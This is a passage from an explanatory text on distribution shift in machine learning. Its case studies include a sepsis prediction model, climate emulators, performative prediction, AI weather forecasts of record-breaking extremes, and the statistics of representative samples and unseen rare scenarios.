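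Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to treat or test for it, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model seems to have relied on doctors' suspicions, and a warning based on those comes too late to help the doctors much.

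The pandemic then changed the patients themselves. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the spring of 2020 even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so the number of alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the increase was probably justified, since patients with COVID-19 were often very ill, but staff had to handle more alerts than anyone had planned for. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

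Epic released a revised version in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. That should reduce the shift between hospitals, but a hospital's patients can still change later, and a model trained on local records can still learn from local doctors' suspicions.

### Seasons as a stand-in for climate change

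Shifts in medicine are often a surprise, but climate scientists know in advance that one is coming, because their models are meant to describe a climate that doesn't exist yet. Detailed physical simulations are slow, so researchers train *emulators*, faster models that imitate all or part of a simulation. An emulator trained on the present climate may be very accurate on held-out data from the same climate, but researchers can't yet test it against the weather of 2070.

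In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether emulators of small-scale processes, such as clouds and convection, work in seasons they weren't trained on. The laws of physics are the same in January and July, but the temperatures and humidities are not, so an emulator that has learned the physics should be able to cope with a new season. The team trained seven emulator designs, most of them leading entries in a public competition, on one season at a time in each of four regions. Repeating this with three random seeds produced 336 trained models. They tested each model on the three seasons it had not seen, for a total of 1,008 out-of-distribution tests.

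A model trained on winter data may have a higher error in summer only because summer is harder to predict. To account for this, the researchers divided each model's error in a season by the error of a model of the same design trained on that season. If a winter model has an error of 6 in summer and a summer model has an error of 4, the ratio is 1.5, so the shift increased the error by 50%.

The ratio generally rose with the difference between the seasons, in all regions and for all designs. There were exceptions, and for some quantities a model trained on another season did better than one trained on the right season. The overall pattern still supports the researchers' main claim that good scores on held-out data from the same climate don't establish that an emulator has learned relations that hold elsewhere.

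To test how well a change of season represents climate change, the researchers trained up to 200 small networks to predict rainfall from observation-based records. They first trained each network on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one, then trained it on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested it on data from 2019 to 2025. In three of the four regions, the networks that performed better under the change of season also performed better under the change of climate. In the fourth, the correlation was unreliable, which the researchers attribute to a climate signal too weak to separate good networks from bad ones.

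The seasonal test therefore ranks emulators better than it predicts how large their errors will be in a warmer world. It is also harsher than real use in one respect, because a working emulator trains on all four seasons. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues go too far when they say that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise, since they tested only designs from one benchmark for one part of the problem.

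They also compared the emulators with a simple physical model of radiation that had only 38 adjustable numbers. This model was much more robust to a change of season, but less accurate in the season it was fitted to. A third model used separate networks for clear and cloudy skies, each given only the inputs relevant to it. It was more robust than the other networks and more accurate than the physical model. Engineers who predict when machines will fail report similar benefits from building in physics. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, reviewed 212 such studies and found consistent gains in accuracy, but too little evidence for some claims that physics fixes the other weaknesses of purely data-driven models.

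### Predictions that change what they predict

Conditions can also change because people act on a model's predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a system that learned from pneumonia patients' records that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the system to decide whom to send home would have stopped giving these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

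The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). In older data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might conclude that it could reduce unemployment by allowing higher inflation. But the pattern depended partly on inflation being unexpected. If workers and firms know that the government intends to raise inflation, they build it into their wages and prices, and unemployment is unlikely to fall much. The *Lucas critique* is that when people base their behaviour on what they expect, a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

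Machine-learning researchers call a general version of this problem *performative prediction*, a term from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and three colleagues. In their theory, the distribution of the data depends on which model people are using. A developer whose model has become inaccurate will retrain it on the latest data, but using the retrained model changes the distribution again.

Suppose a traffic app forecasts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high. The real time is 60 minutes minus half the forecast. When the app forecasts 60 minutes, drivers avoid the road and the journey takes 30. The developer retrains the app on this result, so it forecasts 30 minutes, but then drivers return and the journey takes 45. With further retraining, the next forecasts are 45 and 37.5 minutes, and they gradually settle at 40, where the forecast matches the real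 time.

If drivers respond more strongly, retraining makes the forecasts worse. Suppose the real journey time is 100 minutes minus one and a half times the forecast. A forecast of 40 minutes would still come true, but a forecast of 42 leads to a journey of 37. Retraining on each result then gives journeys of 44.5 and about 33 minutes, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for well-behaved objectives, repeated retraining settles down if the data distribution responds weakly enough to the model.

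A model's predictions can settle down and still lead to bad outcomes. For example, a bank might predict that certain customers will default and charge them such high interest that many do. The prediction is then accurate, and every later test on the bank's records will confirm it, even if most of these customers would have repaid a cheaper loan.

A useful warning can instead make a model look less accurate. Imagine a better sepsis model that flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 20 cases. The records now show 30 cases among the 100 alerts, rather than 50. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the model may learn to classify the 20 patients who were saved as never having been in danger.

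### When old data remain a good guide

The children's clinic could have calculated its 18.2% error rate before buying the model, because the hospital had separate error rates for adults and children and the clinic knew its own mix of patients. One tenth of the adult rate of 2% plus nine tenths of the child rate of 20% is 18.2%. This method is called reweighting, and it works for covariate shift as long as the old data contain every kind of case that matters. The result is less precise, however. If the hospital's test included 10,000 X-rays, only 500 were of children, and the margin of error for children alone is about six points instead of 1.4. The calculation also assumes that children at the clinic resemble children at the hospital, which may be wrong if the clinic treats rarer diseases.

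Label shift can be corrected in much the same way. A doctor who knows that influenza has become rare can recalculate what a positive result means, as in the summer example. Concept shift and new inputs are harder to correct because information about outcomes under the new conditions is missing. Somebody has to collect it or supply a theory that connects the new cases to the old ones.

This kind of reliance on old data requires a stable relation between inputs and outcomes, but that isn't enough. The laws of physics didn't change between the seasons, but the emulators still got worse. The training data must also vary in ways that expose the unreliable clues, and the training method has to make the model use the reliable ones, as Zhao points out. In the cow and camel example, that required a good number of photographs with unusual backgrounds.

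Even when scores fall, models often keep the same ranking. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on unfamiliar data, under certain conditions. D'Amour and colleagues' weak correlation of 0.135 is consistent with this, because all 1,000 of their models had nearly the same score to begin with. After a moderate shift, a developer can usually trust the ranking of two models that scored 60% and 90%, but not of two that scored 90.1% and 90.2%.

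She can also measure past shifts by training on data up to 2015 and testing on 2016, then training on data up to 2016 and testing on 2017, and so on. Each test gives an estimate of the shift term for that year. If the error rose by about half a point in each of ten years, that is good evidence that it will do so again next year, provided that next year's changes are of the same kind. A hospital that had ten such results in 2019 could not have used them to predict the changes that COVID-19 brought the following spring.

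## Can a model forecast weather more extreme than any in its data?

Weather forecasting is a good way to test how well models predict conditions outside their training data, because forecasters can compare them with models that don't depend on past cases.

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how that state changes in short time steps. The equations stay the same when the temperature exceeds the highest ever measured. A leading model of this kind is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

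A learned model is a neural network without those equations. Developers usually train it on data from 1979 onwards in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. The network typically predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, so a five-day forecast takes 20 runs, with each run after the first starting from the previous one's output. Learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physics-based ones, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

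Learned models also do better on ordinary scores, which average the error over all places and days. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three learned models on the weather of 2020. GraphCast and FuXi had smaller errors than HRES for temperature at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather all did better than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times. But record-breaking weather is too rare to affect these averages much.

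### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Researchers can't produce a storm stronger than any on record, so Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from a model's training data. They used FourCastNet, a learned model that takes relatively little compute to train, and ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the team removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data.

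The researchers prepared five versions of the training data and trained five networks on each. They tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5 in ERA5.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the samples, none with strong cyclones | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
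| Strong cyclones everywhere | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Cyclones there strengthened, though less than with all the data |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Cyclones there strengthened, though less than with all the data |

The failure was severe for Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. For each version of the data, the team ran 255 forecasts, using five networks and 51 slightly different starting conditions. With all the data included, almost every forecast reached Category 5, about a day late. With strong cyclones removed, every forecast had the storm weaken at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in them indicated that they were unreliable.

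The networks trained on data with random samples removed did well, so having less data does not explain the failure. The failure did not show up in ordinary scores, because the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the others did.

The networks' training data did contain pressures below 988 hPa, but in storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing moisture, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean were more useful training data. The Western Pacific was the harder test because it accounted for about half of the cyclones removed in the global version. Even so, for 3 of the 13 cyclones tested there, the networks trained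 without that ocean's strong cyclones did about as well as those trained on everything.

The successful networks had trained on examples of similar strength, but they had not learned all the physics of a cyclone. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air near the ground, the inward push of the pressure difference nearly balances the effects of rotation. The forecasts lacked this balance near the centre of the storm, whether or not the training data contained strong cyclones.

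The experiment tested a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5. A storm only slightly stronger than any in the data would be easier to forecast, but the failed forecasts stopped near 980 hPa, only slightly beyond the limit of the tropical data, so there is little sign that these networks would handle even a small jump reliably. Sun and colleagues tested one model and one type of extreme. They expect other learned models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but say this needs testing.

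### Records of heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues used models as their developers had released them and looked for weather more extreme than any in the models' data. They divided the land into cells about 28 kilometres across and found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each cell in each calendar month. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. The counts are high because one heatwave can break the record in many cells and at several times.

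On these cases, HRES had smaller errors than all three learned models at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The learned models forecast too few records, and when a record was broken, they usually forecast weather that was too mild. For heat records, they underestimated the temperature almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern.

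Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models interpolate between past weather patterns and behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the local record. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

### What a single number leaves out

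Two groups replied to the earlier study in October 2026: Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*. Both point out that the study's learned models give one number for each place and time.

Suppose that, given everything known on Monday, Thursday's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A model trained on squared error should report the mean, 38 °C. If the local record is 41 °C, 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the chance of breaking it is 6.7%. A city might want to open cooling centres at that level of risk, but it can't learn the risk from a forecast of 38 °C alone.

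Of 1,000 days with this forecast, about 67 would beat the record. Their average temperature would be 41.9 °C, which is 3.9 degrees above the forecast. On days that beat the record by at least one degree, the forecast would be too low by an average of 4.7 degrees, and on days that beat it by at least two, by 5.6. Even a perfect forecast of the mean therefore underestimates records, and the error grows with the margin by which the record is beaten. Van Velthoven and colleagues make the same point in general terms. The growing underestimate is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a cap.

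But this argument does not explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it represents one way the weather could go rather than an average. If it were a random draw from the distribution in the example, its forecasts would also average 38 °C on the days when the record fell, with larger individual errors. So HRES must have had some other advantage. It could have predicted extremes too readily, or contained information that the learned models lacked.

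For heat, the figures support the first explanation. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted hits and false alarms in forecasts for 2022. Its authors include the first author of the original paper. The table converts the study's rates into numbers per 100 heat records that occurred.

| | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Records missed |
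|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora, another learned model | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |

A forecaster who switched from GraphCast to HRES would catch 23 more records and issue 69 more false alarms. The switch would be worthwhile if missing a record did more than three times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible for a deadly heatwave. HRES generally did better on a score calculated only on days when records were broken, but that score leaves out false alarms. The learned models mostly did better at longer lead times on a score that counts both missed records and false alarms but tends to penalise false alarms more.

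HRES predicted about as many cold and wind records as occurred, so a tendency to overpredict can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues had also anticipated the objection about false alarms, and HRES did better than the learned models on some measures that account for false alarms.

Another way to compare the models fairly is to convert each model's forecasts into probabilities, using what happened after it made similar forecasts. If a model's forecasts of 38 °C are followed by 41 °C one time in fifteen, a forecast of 38 °C counts as a 7% chance of 41 °C. With this correction applied to every model, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and FuXi gave the most information about extremes in most settings. However, this result assumes an ideal correction, and one fitted to past forecasts may work less well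 on future ones.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Weather services express uncertainty by running a model many times with small differences and treating the resulting set of forecasts, an *ensemble*, as a sample of what might happen. If 3 of 50 forecasts exceed 41 °C, the estimated chance of exceeding that temperature is 6%. Newer learned models also produce ensembles, and developers train them to match the whole distribution of outcomes instead of its mean.

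Wessel and colleagues compared two of these, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better on temperature overall. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the learned models had given substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

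Some misses of this kind are unavoidable. In the 38 °C example, 28% of the record-breaking days would be hotter than all 50 forecasts in a perfect ensemble. With 64 forecasts, the number in WeatherNext 2's ensemble, the share would be 23%. Its larger ensemble therefore gave WeatherNext 2 a small advantage.

Statistical correction accounts for much more of the gap. Weather services routinely adjust ensembles that have run too cool or too narrow. After such an adjustment, only 9–16% of records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. So the figure of 39–45% mainly reflects faults in the raw ensemble that forecasters can correct using its past errors, and is little evidence of a limit to physics-based forecasting.

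WeatherNext 2 still had an advantage on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if it wasn't). For heat records forecast three days ahead, its score was 24% better than the raw physics-based ensemble's, while the adjusted ensemble's was only 14% better.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year to see how they performed further beyond the record. They measured the distance beyond the record in standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes for that month, and used a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one at the old record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. For cold, the learned ensembles kept an advantage in nearly all cases.

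The models did less well on wind. Three of the four did better than the physics-based ensemble for winds at the old record, but at ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, two of those three were about 5% worse than the ensemble. The third, ArchesWeatherGen, was still better. GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was worse than the ensemble at the record and at every margin beyond it.

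The growing advantage for heat is weaker evidence than it looks from the percentages. At the largest margin there were only 28 cases, and some may have belonged to the same heatwave. Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble forecast these extreme records about eight times too often. Fewer false alarms are useful to a forecaster, but in the 28 cases when records did fall by that margin, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's.

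### Disagreement over which records fell

The studies' results also depend on which estimate of the weather they treat as true. ERA5 is one estimate, and the starting conditions for HRES forecasts, which come from a newer ECMWF model with finer detail, are another. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES data, but only 317,268 were in both.

The main results judge forecasts against the HRES data, on which developers had further trained the two learned models. When judged against ERA5 instead, those models lost most of their lead over the physics-based ensemble and did worse than it on some measures. By contrast, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the physics-based ensemble in 2020 when judged against ERA5 but did worse than it when judged against the HRES data.

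Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent check, the two learned ensembles again did better than the physics-based one. But 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast from the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Both results are much worse than the earlier 9–17%, perhaps partly because a station measures one spot, while a forecast covers a whole grid cell.

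The data a model is tested against can change which fault it appears to have. Heat records were 48% more common in the HRES data than the physics-based ensemble predicted. When compared with ERA5, the same ensemble predicted the most extreme heat records far too often. The two studies also used different resolutions and margins, so the data may not fully explain the contradiction.

When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single-number forecasts for 2020, whether HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking temperatures depended on which data they measured errors against. For record-breaking wind, HRES had smaller errors whichever data they used. The original finding is therefore better supported for wind than for heat and cold.

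Both replies use only one year of ensemble forecasts. Wessel and colleagues examined only temperature, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Van Velthoven and colleagues used cells roughly 165 kilometres across, too coarse to show local peaks or gusts. Physics World reports that the team behind the original study is now testing probabilistic models too.

### New to one place or new to the whole data set

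A model trained on weather from the whole world may have learned how 40 °C heat develops from the many places that have reached it, even when that temperature is a record for London. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) call this *translocation*, meaning that the model learns from similar events of equal or greater strength elsewhere. They distinguish it from *extrapolation*, which means forecasting an extreme event after learning only from weaker ones.

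One example is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall averaged 60 millimetres in 12 hours over an area of 100 by 100 kilometres, while the highest such average for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Two learned models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well. Although the rain was unprecedented for Dubai, the training data contained many storms of the same type with as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

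To find out whether GraphCast depended on those storms, the researchers trained it further on altered data, in which rainfall from similar storms outside the Dubai area never exceeded 30 millimetres in 12 hours. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres, though it still forecast the winds and pressure well. This is strong evidence that storms elsewhere influence the Dubai forecast, but weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered data taught the model, falsely, that such storms don't produce heavy rain, rather than just leaving heavy rain out. The earlier cyclone experiment was cleaner because it removed the strong storms and trained each network from the beginning.

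Having comparable storms in the data doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. For five other storms that each brought at least 90 millimetres of rain, GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 millimetres five days ahead, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres. Some shortfall is expected when researchers select the most extreme outcomes, because the model forecasts a mean. Sun and colleagues also attribute the shortfall to neural networks learning broad patterns more easily than fine detail, which smooths out the heaviest rain.

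Most of the findings are consistent once we distinguish local records from events absent from all the data. Learned ensembles can forecast many local heat records because similar weather has usually occurred somewhere else. FourCastNet failed on Category 5 cyclones when its training data had no strong tropical cyclones from anywhere, and partly recovered when the data still included those from another ocean. The objection about single-number forecasts doesn't undermine that experiment, because the networks that succeeded and those that failed had the same design and objective.

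The heat studies did not check whether each record was also unprecedented worldwide, so they can't show that learned models extrapolate. No one has published a version of the cyclone experiment with a learned ensemble, which might give some probability to a stronger storm even if its average forecast were too weak. Wessel and colleagues say it is an open question whether learned models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record. A weather service that uses WeatherNext 2 for heat warnings therefore has good reason to run a physics-based model as well when a cyclone approaches.

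## Why are representative data not data on every possible scenario?

The weather data that developers use cover the whole globe since 1979, and they are about as fair a record of recent weather as anyone could want. They still contain no storm stronger than the strongest since 1979. Someone who calls a data set representative may be making any of three claims:

- *Shared distribution*: the cases in training and the cases in use come from the same distribution.
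- *Fair sample*: the data are a fair sample of that distribution, because nothing in the way people collected them favoured some cases over others.
- *Full coverage*: the data contain every scenario that could arise.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. A hospital that picks 10,000 of last year's chest X-rays at random has a fair sample, but it may have missed a rare tumour. A teaching collection with one X-ray for every known lung disease covers all the diseases, but it isn't a fair sample, because pneumonia is far more common than most of them. A fair sample from 2019 no longer shared a distribution with the hospital's patients in April 2020.

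Standard learning theory assumes a shared distribution and a fair sample, but it doesn't require data on every possible scenario. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, doesn't depend on the number of possible scenarios, so it would hold even if no two X-rays were alike and the test covered almost none of the possible images.

Opinion polls work for the same reason. A random sample of 1,000 voters usually gives a party's support to within about three percentage points, although it leaves out nearly everybody. If one voter in 100,000 belongs to a small religious sect, the poll has a 99% chance of including none of its members. The poll can still measure the party's support well, but it is a poor way to find out whether the sect exists.

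The theory's guarantees are about average error, which a rare scenario barely affects, as with the rings of stones that KataGo misjudged.

### Meanings of "representative sample"

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four articles in 1979 and 1980 on what people mean by a "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) takes six senses of the term from the first two articles. The hospital examples below are invented.

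| Sense | What the speaker means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acclaim | The data are good, for no stated reason | A brochure calls the X-rays "representative" |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing favoured some cases over others | The hospital picks patients by lottery |
| Miniature | Each group has the same share as in the population | 5% of the X-rays are of children, as are 5% of the patients |
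| Typical or ideal case | One case stands for a group | A textbook prints a classic pneumonia |
| Coverage | Every relevant group appears | The collection includes every known lung disease |
| A term to make precise later | The writer goes on to describe the sampling | A report explains how staff chose the X-rays |

*Statistics and language*, a chapter of an online statistics book, reports that Kruskal and Mosteller identified nine meanings of "representative" in total. The remaining three are a particular sampling method, a sample that allows good estimates, and a sample that is good enough for a particular purpose.

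The same chapter discusses whether "representative" describes a sample or the process that produced it. Five random draws from a symmetric distribution have a 1 in 32 chance of all lying above the mean. Many people would call that sample unrepresentative, although nothing went wrong with the process. If every representative sample had to include values on both sides of the mean, a statistician with a representative sample of five measurements could be certain that the mean lay between the lowest and the highest. Learning theory assumes that the process is fair, and its probabilities account for the chance of a lopsided sample.

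The hope that a sample can match its population on every variable at once is old. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) describe how the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed sampling to an international meeting in 1895, when many of his colleagues trusted only complete counts. Kiaer compared a sample to a small barrel with the same mix of contents as a very large one. Chasalow and Levy call this the ideal of universal representativeness.

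No sample can match a population on every variable and every combination of variables. Nobody can check every variable, and even thirty yes-or-no facts about a person allow more than a billion combinations, so a sample of a million people must leave out over 99.9% of them. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman avoided this problem by defining a representative *method* instead of a representative sample. With such a method, a statistician may deliberately pick more people from a small group than its share of the population would give, as long as she knows everyone's chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards.

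Machine-learning researchers appeal to coverage more often than to matching proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced data sets at a major conference in 2021. They found some notion of coverage in 61%, the idea of a miniature with matching proportions in 14%, and unjustified praise of the data as representative in 9%. One example of such praise concerns a collection of questions whose answers depend on the date. Its 2021 datasheet (a document describing a data set's origin and uses) calls the collection, a sample from long Wikipedia passages, "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

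This can't be true as a claim about coverage. Wikipedia doesn't record where most people worked in 2012, and no sample from 2021 can show who will be president of France in 2035. The researchers could have defended the narrower claim that they had taken a fair sample of the dated facts in long Wikipedia passages.

### Choosing between a miniature and coverage

A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between matching the population's proportions and including enough of every group. Suppose 90% of workers in a state earn $50,000, the other 10% earn $30,000, and a model must predict the same income for everyone. The prediction that minimises squared error in training is the mean of the training sample. The table shows the result, in thousands of dollars, for this state and for another where only 20% earn $50,000.

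| Training sample | Prediction | Squared error in the first state | Squared error in the second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature (90% higher earners) | 48 | 36 | 260 |
| Coverage (half from each group) | 40 | 100 | 100 |

The miniature gives a better model than the coverage sample for the state it came from, but a worse one for a state with a different mix.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found the same pattern in American census data. They predicted the logarithm of income for 195,665 Californian workers from nine facts, including age, education and hours worked. Each time, they set aside a fifth of the workers for testing and trained simple linear models on either all the rest or samples of 31,306 of them. For the miniature, they matched the proportions of 54 groups defined by age, sex and race. For one coverage sample, they made workers more likely to be picked if few others resembled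 them. For another, they used a method that favours samples whose members differ widely from each other.

| Training data | Squared error in California | Difference between predictions for White and Native American workers |
|---|---|---|
| All the training data | 0.791 | 0.229 |
| Miniature | 0.792 | 0.240 |
| Coverage, favouring unusual workers | 0.832 | 0.164 |
| Coverage, favouring varied samples | 0.799 | 0.214 |

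The miniature did almost as well as the full data set with a fifth of the data. The sample that favoured unusual workers had a 5% higher error in California. But when the researchers applied the models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, this sample gave better predictions than the miniature in 41 of the 50, with an average improvement of 4%. They found a similar trade-off when they started from Massachusetts.

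The last column measures how far apart the distributions of predicted incomes are, with 0 meaning no difference. A model can lower this number by missing real differences in pay, so a smaller number isn't necessarily better. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also compared predictions among people with similar real incomes. The coverage sample that favoured unusual workers did best on that comparison too, though all the differences were tiny.

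Part of the trade-off comes from using a simple model. If the model in the invented example could give each group its own prediction, it would learn $50,000 and $30,000 from either sample. The developer can also apply Neyman's correction to the coverage sample, counting each higher earner nine times as much as each lower earner, and recover the miniature's prediction of $48,000. She can't use weights to make up for a group that is missing from her data, because she has no examples to weight. If she can't tell where customers will use her model, she has a good reason to start with coverage.

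Neither Californian sample could include a kind of worker who doesn't live in California. A coverage sample includes more of the kinds of worker that somebody has already found, but it still leaves out many possible scenarios.

### How many rare scenarios a large data set misses

Suppose a driving company wants to train a model on a million independent cases. There are 10,000 rare scenarios, such as a mattress on the motorway or a horse in a tunnel, and each makes up one case in a million. Together they account for 1% of cases, and common scenarios account for the rest.

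The chance that a given rare scenario is absent from all million cases is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.368, or 37%.

The company should therefore expect its data to contain the rare scenarios as follows.

| Times a scenario appears | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Never | 3,679 |
| Once | 3,679 |
| Twice | 1,839 |
| Three times or more | 803 |

About 3,680 scenarios are missing from the training data, although the company sampled fairly and the distribution didn't change. In later use, they will make up about 0.37% of cases, so a fleet that handles a million cases a day will meet one of them about 3,680 times a day.

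A fair held-out test includes these cases at the same rate. If the model failed on every missing scenario and got everything else right, it would make about 37 errors in a test of 10,000 cases and score 99.6%. The score would be accurate, but the company couldn't tell from it whether the errors were trivial or fatal. A scenario that appears only once in the training data may be no safer than a missing one, because one case hardly affects training.

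With ten million cases, the company would expect to miss fewer than one of the 10,000 scenarios. But there may be even rarer ones. If another million scenarios each arise once in a billion cases, 99% of them will be missing even from ten million cases, and the missing ones will make up about 0.1% of later cases. How quickly this share falls as the company collects more data depends on how often each rare scenario arises, which the company doesn't know in advance.

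### Estimating the share of cases that are new

The company can nevertheless estimate the missing share without knowing what is missing. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

share of later cases that are of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases.

In the example, the company would find 3,679 scenarios that appear exactly once among the million cases. Dividing 3,679 by a million gives 0.37%, the share it wanted to know.

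This works because a new case from the same distribution relates to the data in almost the same way as each existing case relates to the others. If the company compared each of its million cases with all the rest, 3,679 would have no match, because those are the cases whose kind appeared only once. The chance that a new case is of an unseen kind is therefore about 3,679 in a million.

After n cases, a scenario with frequency p contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing share and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of the estimate. These are nearly equal when p is small.

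The estimate goes wrong if the cases aren't independent. Suppose the million cases are frames from 20,000 video clips, each with 50 frames of a single scenario. A scenario that makes up one frame in a million now has a 2% chance of appearing in the data. About 9,800 of the 10,000 rare scenarios are missing, and they will make up 0.98% of later frames. But every scenario that does appear fills at least 50 frames, so no scenario appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. If the company counts clips instead, it will find about 196 scenarios that appear in exactly one clip, and 196 ÷ 20,000 gives the right answer of 0.98%.

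The company also has to decide what counts as a kind of scenario. If it treats "an animal on the road" as one kind, the data probably include it many times. If it separates horses from cows, night from day and wet roads from dry ones, many of the combinations will appear once or never. If it treats every frame as a separate kind, the estimate is 100%. The usefulness of the estimate therefore depends on the grouping, and even with a good grouping, the estimate doesn't show which scenarios are missing or how much harm they could do.

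### Driving millions of miles without a failure

A simpler record is the number of trials a system has completed without a certain kind of failure. If the true chance of failure is p per trial, the chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can say with 95% confidence that her death rate is below about 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

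Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, since 3 ÷ 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

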